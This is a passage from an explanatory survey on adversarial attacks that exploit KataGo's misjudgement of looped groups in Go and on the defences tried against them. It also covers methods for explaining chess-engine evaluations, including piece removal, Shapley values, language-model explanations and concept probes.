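Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, and then beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The adversary had therefore found a general strategy, not a sequence of moves that worked only against one set of weights.

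### Groups that form a loop

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Most groups branch like a tree, but a cyclic group forms a loop with enemy stones inside.

The adversary first builds a small group that seems lost. KataGo surrounds it with a loop of stones. Over many moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from the outside. If KataGo doesn't break out in time, the adversary fills the loop's last liberties and captures it.

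In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround KataGo's loop of stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

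David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. As information passes around the loop from layer to layer, the network doesn't detect when that information returns to a point already counted, so it overestimates the loop's liberties.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu adds that loops are rare in training and break a common rule of thumb about eyes. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. The rule is that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but in some loops such an eye is real. A network that had learned this rule would misjudge a safe loop as lost. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because the adversary exploits the opposite mistake, in which the network judges a loop safe when it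 can be captured.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues also looked for signs of the error in KataGo's activations. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the loop closed in one and broken in the other. The difference didn't affect the best move or who was winning, but many versions of KataGo scored the two positions very differently. The pairs can therefore also be used to check whether a network's evaluations are consistent.

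Each of KataGo's layers produces a set of grids called channels, and each channel has one activation per intersection. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on loops. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the loop was broken in both positions.

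This evidence is a correlation in a handful of positions. The researchers didn't change these channels to see whether the score would change. The later version already differed clearly from the older one at around layer 16, so the error may begin well before layer 26. A probe trained to detect loops could help find where it begins.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of its games against the newest network without search, and none of 400 games with search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

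In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. The table shows how adversaries trained against each network performed. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research.

| Network | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Hand-picked positions | 4,096 | 65% |
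| KataGo, December 2023 | Hand-picked positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More hand-picked positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go transformer | Different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The hand-picked positions protected KataGo from the original adversary but not from variations on its method. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network. The next adversary beat the May network with a larger, oblong loop.

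Another adversary, which didn't use loops, set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won much less often when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. After nine rounds, however, the last adversary still won 42% of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits, despite using only about a quarter as much computing for training. All the adversaries used loops, but the loops differed in size, location and the stones inside them, differences that a human defender would hardly notice. KataGo seems to have learned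 to handle particular kinds of loop without learning how to handle loops in general.

The third defence tested whether the local view of convolutional layers causes the error. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer through self-play until it reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which hadn't trained against this transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the error. They suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only itself may never have to learn to judge loops. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

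### KataGo since 2024

The newest network in these experiments is from May 2024. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions with loops that it used to misjudge. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because loops can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training examples to cover them all.

KataGo's training site added two strong new networks in March and April 2026. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), KataGo's release notes from late May, announced experimental support for training transformers, which the playing program couldn't yet run. The Go analysis service AI Sensei says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since released transformer networks. It reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights but doesn't mention loops. The earlier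 results give no reason to assume that greater strength or a transformer design has removed the weakness. Finding out would require training an adversary against the new networks.

### Rare positions and deeper search

Loops almost never arise in normal play, so misjudging them hardly affects the average accuracy of KataGo's scores, and KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary games. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can create a loop on purpose. Wang, Gleave and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary had lost and found that it had still produced a loop, or a loop with one stone missing, in every one. The adversary lost because it failed to capture the loop in time or because KataGo broke out, sometimes by making routine moves. People who use KataGo to review ordinary games have reason to distrust the score when a loop appears.

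More search also helps KataGo, as the adversary's falling win rates show. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits and repeated the search with more visits. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight. But these positions came from games against an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits.

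The final version had trained against much deeper searches, and its traps took more moves to play out. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in games where KataGo searched less. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits. As with chess fortresses, a deeper search mostly reaches positions that the network overrates for the same reason.

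### What a failed search for adversaries shows

If an adversary wins none of 400 games, its true win rate is probably below 0.75%, but another adversary may do much better. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the second defence, the new adversaries did poorly, but the ninth adversary later beat the versions of KataGo from all three rounds, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that the three versions were no more secure than the last one.

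A separate adversary trained against the final version of KataGo won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and then stopped improving. The ninth adversary won 42% against the same network even when KataGo used 16 times as much search as that. A tester who had only the separate adversary might have wrongly concluded that 4,096 visits made KataGo almost safe.

A failed search for an adversary still provides evidence about how much computing an attack needs. If a method beats an unprotected network but fails against a protected one with the same amount of computing, the protection has raised the amount that method needs. The defences partly worked in this sense, because the new adversaries needed more computing to reach a given win rate. Anyone reporting a failed search should therefore say what access the adversary had, how it started, how much computing its training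 used and how deeply the target searched. They should also show that the same method can find a known weakness in another network.

Years of ordinary use are even weaker evidence that a network has no exploitable weakness. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, nobody had exploited loops of stones against it before their work. They also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Neither team attacked a chess program, so their results don't show whether Stockfish or Leela has a weakness that an opponent could exploit as reliably.

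## Explaining a single score piece by piece or in words

A handwritten evaluation function's score is a sum of named terms, so listing the terms explains the score. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) shows Stockfish's breakdown for one position. In the middlegame column, White gains 0.83 pawns from mobility but loses 0.79 to Black's passed pawns and 0.73 to material. With nine smaller terms included, the total is -1.03, an advantage for Black. The neural network scored the same position at +1.54, an advantage for White, with no comparable breakdown.

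To explain a score piece by piece, researchers have tried changing the position and rescoring it, or training a second model to predict the results. These methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they also work on programs whose weights are secret. Others have trained language models to explain positions in words.

### Removing a piece and rescoring

To find out how much a piece contributes, a tester can take it off the board and score the position again. If E(P) is the score of position P, the value of piece x is

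v(x) = E(P) - E(P without x).

From June 2021, Stockfish's "eval" command printed this value for every piece except the kings. It used the network without a search, so the values described the network alone. The developers removed the display in April 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026). A browser command described in Lichess' *The REAL value of chess pieces* makes the same kind of comparison.

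In the 2021 position, White's queen was worth 12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.04. Black's pawn on h4 counted 1.17 in White's favour. It stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, so it seems to be blocking Black's attack. But removing the pawn would leave White's king in check with Black to move, which can't happen in a legal game. The 1.17 therefore depends on the network's score for an impossible position.

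The values also don't add up to the network's score of +1.54. They total about +16.2, partly because pieces work together, and removing them one at a time counts the benefit of their cooperation once for each piece involved.

### Shapley values

Suppose piece A alone is worth 3, piece B alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 6. Removing A from the pair lowers the score by 5, and removing B lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 8, but the pair is worth only 6. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this mismatch by adding the pieces one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each piece adds to the score.

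| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | 3 |
| B, then A | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

A gets 4 and B gets 2, for a total of 6. Shapley values always add up this way. Pieces that can replace each other also get credit. If A alone, B alone and both together are all worth 6, removing just one piece doesn't change the score, so the removal method gives each piece 0, while their Shapley values are 3 each.

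For n pieces, the value of piece x is

φ(x) = sum over S of [|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!] × [f(S with x) - f(S)].

Here S runs through every set of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in it, and f(S) is the score when only those pieces are on the board. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before x.

### Shapley values for chess pieces

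*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) uses SHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values, to attribute a chess engine's score to individual pieces. Spinnato took scores from Stockfish 17.1 and converted them into White's winning chances with the Lichess formula. In one example, White has rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen.

| Pieces besides the kings | White's chances |
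|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook e3 | 98% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook e3 | 28.3% |
| Queen and rook e4 | 27.7% |
| All three | 50% |

The rook on e3 raises the score by 48 percentage points when only the kings are on the board, 1.4 when the other rook is also there, 26.6 when the queen is there instead, and 22.3 when both are. The formula gives these cases weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the rook's value is 28 points. The other rook also gets 28 and the queen gets -56. The three values add up to zero, which fits a score of 50%. Simply removing each piece in turn from the full board would give 22.3, 21.7 and -49.7, which don't add up to zero.

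No engine can score a board without a king, so Spinnato's program never removes the kings and can't give them a value. In one of the paper's examples, the best move is a king move, and the explanation can't show why it is best. If removing other pieces makes a position illegal, the program gives the turn to the other side. If the position is still illegal, for instance because both kings are in check, the program scores it as 50%, even if one side has an extra queen.

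The values often agree with what a chess player would expect. In an endgame with one rook each, White's active rook was worth 56 points and Black's trapped rook only 32. Spinnato also compared Stockfish and Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gave White a 90.6% chance, while Leela gave White 67.1%. Stockfish valued White's advanced rook well above Black's queen in the corner, while Leela valued them about equally. Part of the disagreement may come from the programs' different centipawn scales.

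Spinnato evaluated the method only on chosen examples like these and did not test whether the explanations help players or match a known cause. The scores explained in these examples come from searches. Stockfish searched the original position for five seconds but each altered one for only a tenth of a second, so some of the differences in score may come from the shorter searches.

The method is also limited by how much computing it needs. Fourteen pieces besides the kings can form 16,384 different sets, which Spinnato considers about the practical limit, and thirty can form more than a billion. For crowded boards, the program has to rely on a sample of at most 10,000 sets.

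### Why removal can mislead

Removing pieces creates positions unlike those the network learned from. A middlegame in which White is missing only a queen hardly ever occurs between strong players. Removing a defender may leave another piece open to capture, and Stockfish's training program skips many positions of that kind. The change in score then mixes the piece's contribution with the network's error on the altered board. If a network correctly gives White 60% with a certain knight but wrongly gives 40% instead of 50% without it, the knight seems twice as valuable as it is.

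Shapley values can make this problem worse, because most of the sets they average over are missing about half the pieces. They therefore measure what a piece is worth on average across many strange positions, and Spinnato warns that they don't show what would happen if the piece were removed from the current position.

Removing a piece can also change other parts of the position. In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn on f4 gets a value of -16 points, supposedly because it blocks White's own rook. Spinnato's blog post of the same title gives the position with White to move. Without the pawn, the rook checks Black's king on White's turn, which is illegal, so the program gives the turn to Black, who is then checkmated. Some of the pawn's negative value therefore comes from the change of turn.

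A tester can reduce these problems by making smaller changes, such as moving a piece to a less useful square, and by discarding illegal positions instead of repairing them. For positions with few pieces, including all eight positions in the queen and two rooks example, the tester can use tablebases to check whether the scores are right.

### Models that predict the value of pieces and squares

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict removal values, so that a user doesn't have to run an engine twice for every piece. They had Stockfish 17 search to depth 20 with and without each piece, which produced 12.3 million values from grandmaster games played in 2023 and 11.7 million from Magnus Carlsen's games. The table shows the average error in centipawns on games held out of training.

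| What the predictor receives | Grandmaster games | Carlsen's games |
|---|---|---|
| The piece and its square | 78 | 83 |
| The piece, its square and the whole board | 65 | 73 |

Including the whole board reduced the error by 16% and 13%. For example, the predictor valued a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns in a game where pawns blocked its diagonal, and at 950 in one where it was attacking. The version without the board valued both bishops at 539. But an error of 65 centipawns is still large when a typical pawn in these data was worth about 150. The predictor's input also omits whose turn it is, which can decide whether a piece is safe.

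Tang and colleagues also calculated an average value for each kind of piece. With a pawn as 1, a knight was worth 3.29 and a bishop 3.54, close to the usual figures. A rook was worth 3.77 and a queen 5.14, well below their traditional values of 5 and 9 or 10. They suspect these values are low because Stockfish's scale follows the chances of winning. A side that has lost the equivalent of a knight is usually losing already, so further losses change the score less. If they are right, the queen's low value reflects how Stockfish reports its scores rather than the queen's strength in chess.

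PAWN's values therefore explain Stockfish 17, including its search. They describe chess itself only to the extent that Stockfish scores the altered positions correctly. For a single score, removing the piece and running Stockfish gives a more accurate explanation than PAWN does.

In *On the Value of Chess Squares*, Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023) estimated how valuable a given piece is on a given square. They used Stockfish 16 to score positions from more than 2,000 grandmaster games and more than 2,000 of Carlsen's games, and labelled every piece with the score of its position. They then trained a small network to predict that score from only the piece's colour, type and square.

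The results match many chess maxims. White's knights had their lowest values in the corners a1 and h1 and higher values closer to the opponent's side. Pawns gained value after crossing the fourth rank. Gupta and colleagues also report that advanced pawns are more dangerous on the king's side than on the queen's side, which they say is not common knowledge. They give no figure for the network's accuracy.

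These values show which squares are associated with good positions, but not what a piece contributes. The network receives no information about the rest of the board, so at best it can predict the average score of all positions with a white knight on f5. In Carlsen's games that average was positive, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that a knight there often confers an advantage. But players may get a knight to f5 mainly when their attack is already succeeding, in which case the positive average reflects an advantage they had before the knight got there.

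The study describes how Stockfish scores positions that grandmasters reach. Repeating it with Leela's scores for the same positions would show how much the results depend on the engine. The study can't explain any single score, because it gives a knight on f5 the same value in every position. Other researchers have fitted AlphaZero's scores to human concepts such as material instead of to squares.

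### Explanations in words

A list of piece values doesn't show what a piece is doing. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents Queen, a program from Princeton University that explains its moves in writing. It joins Leela's BT5 network to SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model. Added attention layers let the language model use the activations of Leela's layers as it writes.

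Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these connecting layers to answer factual questions, such as which pieces attack d5 after a given series of moves. The answers were 96% correct even on the hardest type of question. They then trained the model on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, and after that ran seven rounds in which it learned from its own analysis. In each round, the current version explained the position after each of three candidate moves. Another language model merged the three texts into one explanation of the original position, which was used to train the next version.

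Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the rating of the Leela network alone, and the other ratings come from the Princeton paper.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Leela's BT5 network | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Early version of Queen, before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| The same early version without the Leela network | 514 |

The last figure, 514, means little as a rating, because that version, which received the board as text instead of Leela's activations, lost all 32 of its games. Novaknown subtracts 514 from Queen's 2697 to find what Leela contributes, but it is fairer to compare 514 with the early version's 1782, since nobody put a model without Leela through the seven rounds. An early version that had Leela but skipped the factual questions also lost every game. The language model therefore has to learn to use a strong network, as well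 as have access to it.

Queen is better at choosing moves than at explaining them. Its first move avoided a serious mistake in 91.6% of 1,000 tactical puzzles, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade both models' explanations from 1 to 5. For correct use of chess concepts, it gave Queen 2.76 and itself 3.61. No human players graded the explanations, and GPT-5.6-Sol may favour its own style. But some errors are easy to confirm. In a sample explanation, Queen writes that a black knight on f8 is "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

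The training method gives a stronger reason to doubt that Queen's words describe why it chose a move. When the other language model merged the three texts, it had to recommend the move with the best numerical evaluation, even if the text for another move sounded more favourable. It then wrote reasons to fit that move. The researchers replaced the evaluation in the merged text with Stockfish's, and Queen learned from the resulting texts.

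To check whether Queen copies Leela's preferred move and attaches a reason afterwards, Bhaskar and colleagues took 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. Queen's choice differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them. This is good evidence against plain copying, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons determined the choice, since Queen could choose its own move and still generate a reason afterwards.

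*Ask ChessBase on the Mac* (ChessBase, 2026) advertises a commercial feature that answers questions about a position in plain language, and claims that it gives "the REASON behind" an evaluation, "backed by an engine check". The example is a question about both sides' plans in a game between Gukesh and Sindarov. An engine check can catch a bad move in the answer, but even a sound plan may have little to do with why the engine's score was high.

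### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

An explanation can be sound chess analysis and still be wrong about why the network gave its score. Suppose the explanation is that White is better because of a strong knight on d6. A human coach might agree, even though the network's score depends mostly on Black's exposed king. The judge of Queen's explanations compared them with Stockfish's best moves, but that comparison can't detect this kind of error.

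A tester can check the explanation by changing the position. They move only the knight, to a square where it does little, and score the position again. If the text is meant to explain the network itself, they score it without a search. Then they make a change not covered in the text, such as giving Black's king more shelter. If the score changes little when the knight moves but a lot when the king gets more shelter, the reason in the text is wrong. The limits of piece removal also apply here, so the altered positions should be legal and resemble ones from real games.

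Another test uses an evaluation function whose workings are already known. Stockfish 15.1, for example, can print the terms of its handwritten function. A tester can ask a language model to explain one of the function's scores without showing it the printout, then compare the two. In the 2021 position, Black's passed pawns lowered White's middlegame score by 0.79 and king safety lowered it by only 0.27, so an explanation that mainly blamed White's exposed king would be wrong, even if it sounded convincing. A method that fails this test deserves little trust on a harder case such as a neural network, though a method that passes might still fail there.

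Queen allows a more direct test because it writes its analysis before its final move and evaluation. A tester can stop it before it names a move, replace one of its reasons with a false one, and let it continue. If the move and evaluation almost never change, the reasons probably had little influence on them. If they do change, the reasons affect Queen's choice, but they may still misdescribe what Leela's network computed. To check that, the tester has to change Leela's activations, for instance those for the knight's square, and see whether the stated reason and the evaluation change together.

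## Looking for human concepts inside the network

Black's exposed king can be the real reason a network scores a position as better for White only if the network computes something like king safety. To find out whether it does, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict a chosen concept from the network's activations.

### How a probe works

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that a program can compute for any position. One was whether the player to move has two bishops (1 if so, 0 if not). Others were terms of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function, such as material, mobility and king safety. They added 116 concepts of their own.

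They took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, and set aside up to 100,000 positions for training each probe and 30,000 for testing it. A program computed the concept's value for every position. AlphaZero's network supplied the activations, 16,384 numbers in each of its 20 layers. The probe for one concept and one layer is a weighted sum:

predicted value = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The chess network itself stays unchanged. Training also penalizes large weights in a way that pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. Such a simple probe can't work out king safety for itself. If it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the work.

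For concepts with many possible values, the measure of success is

r² = 1 - (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 1 and the probe's squared error is 0.25, r² is 0.75. For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues tested the probe on equal numbers of yes and no examples, then rescaled its accuracy so that 50% correct counts as 0 and 100% as 1.

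A probe can score high on a concept the network hasn't computed, because the input already contains the position of every piece. For example, a probe can count White's queens from the input alone. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, to measure what the network's layers add, and on an untrained network with random weights, to measure what training adds. As a third control, they trained probes to predict random numbers. These probes scored zero everywhere, so the method doesn't find concepts in noise.

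### What the probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for every layer and for networks saved at many points over a million training steps. Most concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000 and then quickly became easier. In the trained network, the results usually improved over the first layers and levelled off by about layer 10. The table includes details from the longer 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

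| Concept | How well probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from step 64,000 |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one | improves through all 20 layers |
| Stockfish 8's material score | after step 100,000, worse in the later layers |
| Stockfish 8's threats and imbalance terms | best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | poor in every layer |

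When a concept becomes harder to read in later layers, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or it may have stored it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. Probing only the last layer would miss such concepts. Many of the concepts that were hard to read in every layer involved pawns. The penalty on weights may be part of the reason, because there are usually more pawns than any other type of piece, and a probe needs weights for many squares to track them.

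The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score included 12 positions that it rated too favourably for White. In all 12, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish handles such positions with an extra search of captures, but AlphaZero has no such search, so its network has to evaluate them itself.

### Predicting the score from concepts

Finding a concept in a layer doesn't show how it relates to the score. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the value head's output v from the concepts alone:

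predicted v = tanh(w · c + b).

Here c lists the concepts' values, and tanh maps any number to the range from -1 to 1, as the value head does. The first fit used only the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.15 for a pawn and 0.45 for a knight. The predicted v would then be 0.15 for an extra pawn and 0.42 for an extra knight, and a knight would be worth three pawns by the ratio of the weights.

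After 128,000 training steps, the weights for AlphaZero were close to the piece values in chess books, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. When Tang and colleagues estimated Stockfish's piece values by removing pieces, they got much lower values for rooks and queens. The tanh may explain part of the difference, because it accounts for each additional piece having a smaller effect.

McGrath and colleagues then used six terms from Stockfish's handwritten function. Material and space were the first to help predict the score, at step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after step 8,000 and became much more important from step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, noticed a similar order when he studied games between networks from different stages of training, before seeing the other results. He found that the network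 from step 16,000 often misjudged material, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

### Separate training runs, different openings

Probes gave similar results for a second training run, but networks from separate runs can still rank different moves highest. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on a famous opening, the Ruy Lopez. The table shows the policy head's probabilities for Black's third move.

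| Black's move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Many human experts consider the first two moves equally good. The networks' strong preferences are consistent with this, because they are move probabilities, not scores. The policy head guides the search and learns from the search's visit counts, so training may turn a small early preference into a large one. An explanation of why AlphaZero prefers the pawn move may therefore apply to only some of its training runs.

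### Readable but perhaps unused

The main objection to probing is that a network may contain a concept without using it to compute the score. In AlphaZero, the value head and policy head share 20 layers, so information about king safety could help choose moves without affecting the score. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. If exposed kings usually have an enemy queen nearby, a probe for king safety could succeed by detecting the queen.

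McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. They explain that a direct test is difficult because changing one concept on the board often changes others. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can change the activations instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output may then be meaningless.

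### Stockfish's network and its handwritten function

Stockfish 14.1 contained both a neural network and the older handwritten function, so researchers could compare the two on the same positions. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) does this for 100,000 positions. It tries to predict each function's score from the 13 handwritten terms and uses Shapley values to divide the explained variation among those terms.

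| Term | Handwritten function | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance (such as a bonus for two bishops) | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| All 13 terms | 1.000 | 0.749 |

The first column adds up to 1 because the handwritten function is the sum of these terms. The network's published shares add up to about three quarters, although the paper's text puts the explained variation at less than half. Either way, a substantial part of the network's score depends on something the handwritten terms don't capture.

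The network may still take king safety into account despite the concept's small share. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the handwritten function and the network clearly favored opposite sides. The handwritten function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation of the attack was more realistic. The network seems to have learned a different and better measure of king safety. A probe trained on the handwritten definition can therefore fail even if the network represents the concept.

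The network also recognized some forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the handwritten function could handle only with search. McGrath and colleagues had found similar abilities in AlphaZero, but those might have come from training its policy head. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so a network can learn such tactics without one.

Pálsson and Björnsson trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. The result for "winnable", the second most important term for the score, was more than four times as high on the hidden layer as on the input, while the result for space, one of the least important, hardly changed.

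### Removing a concept from the training data

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, a 2024 follow-up by Pálsson and Björnsson, tested whether that pattern holds more generally. They trained six Stockfish 15.1 networks, each without a different concept. To remove the bishop pair, for example, they left out every training position in which only one side had two bishops. Each network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions.

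| Left out of training: positions where | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson invented the last concept, expecting it to be irrelevant. Its loss is within the margin of error, so leaving out some positions does little harm in itself. As expected, the network trained without a lone queen valued the queen about half a pawn lower, and the one trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop.

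They then trained probes on the complete network. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, although leaving out the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much as leaving out the knight pair. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in Elo was 0.69. With only six concepts, this estimate is very uncertain, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about -0.3 to 0.96.

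Pálsson and Björnsson got better results by subtracting the probe's accuracy on the network trained without the concept from its accuracy on the complete network. This difference had a correlation with the loss in Elo of 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were themselves small neural networks. If a probe can still detect a concept after it has been removed from the training data, the concept may just be easy to compute from the board. The method requires training a new network for every concept, which is practical for Stockfish's small network but not for most large ones.

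Linear probes can also miss information that is present. In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, a linear probe became worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen. Yet the network could reconstruct the board almost perfectly, so the numbers must have contained that information. A neural-network probe recovered it much better. But a more powerful probe is also more likely to compute the concept itself, which is why McGrath and colleagues preferred linear ones.

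The loss in Elo depends on more than whether a network uses a concept. A network trained without lone queens still encounters them in its games, and it plays badly there partly because the positions are unfamiliar. The loss also depends on how often such positions arise, so it could be almost zero for a concept that is decisive but rarely comes up.

These experiments used Stockfish 14.1 and 15.1. Their figures shouldn't be applied to versions with threat inputs, because those networks no longer have to compute attacks themselves.

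### Testing whether the network uses a concept

A more direct test is to strengthen a concept inside a trained network and check whether the network's behaviour changes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used 100 puzzles for each of several strategic themes. For each theme, they found an associated direction in a layer's activations, which is a list of weights like a probe's. They then shifted the activations slightly in that direction. The policy head solved more of the theme's puzzles, and the gain was larger for directions that had identified the theme more reliably in new positions. This is evidence that the concepts influence AlphaZero's moves, but the test didn't measure the value head's score.

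Other researchers compared probes with behaviour in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. One of the first patterns beginners learn is the bridge, two stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. To test a program's behaviour, a researcher can have the opponent take one cell and check whether the program takes the other.

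*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the network of an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 by 9 board represents human concepts, and whether the program uses them. According to Pálsson and Björnsson's summary, the program's search discovered concepts during self-play before the network learned to represent them. Concepts for long-term planning were in the middle layers, and those for short-term planning near the end of the game were in the last layers.

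Unless the tester turns off the search, a program can therefore pass a behavioural test for a concept that its network hasn't learned yet.

### Searching for concepts that people don't have

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to test. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without naming them first. They ran AlphaZero's search on a position and compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a direction v in a layer's activations such that

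v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

after every move of the two lines. If the preferred plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. From the directions that satisfy this, they chose one with small weights, most of them zero.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. Along the preferred line they are [3, 1] and then [4, 1], and along a rejected line they are [1, 2] and then [2, 3]. The direction [1, 0] qualifies because it gives 3 and 4 for the preferred line, which is higher at each step than the 1 and 2 it gives for the rejected line. The direction [0, 1] doesn't qualify, since it gives 1 and 1 for the preferred line and 2 and 3 for the rejected one.

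To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, chose different moves. They then filtered the results in two ways.

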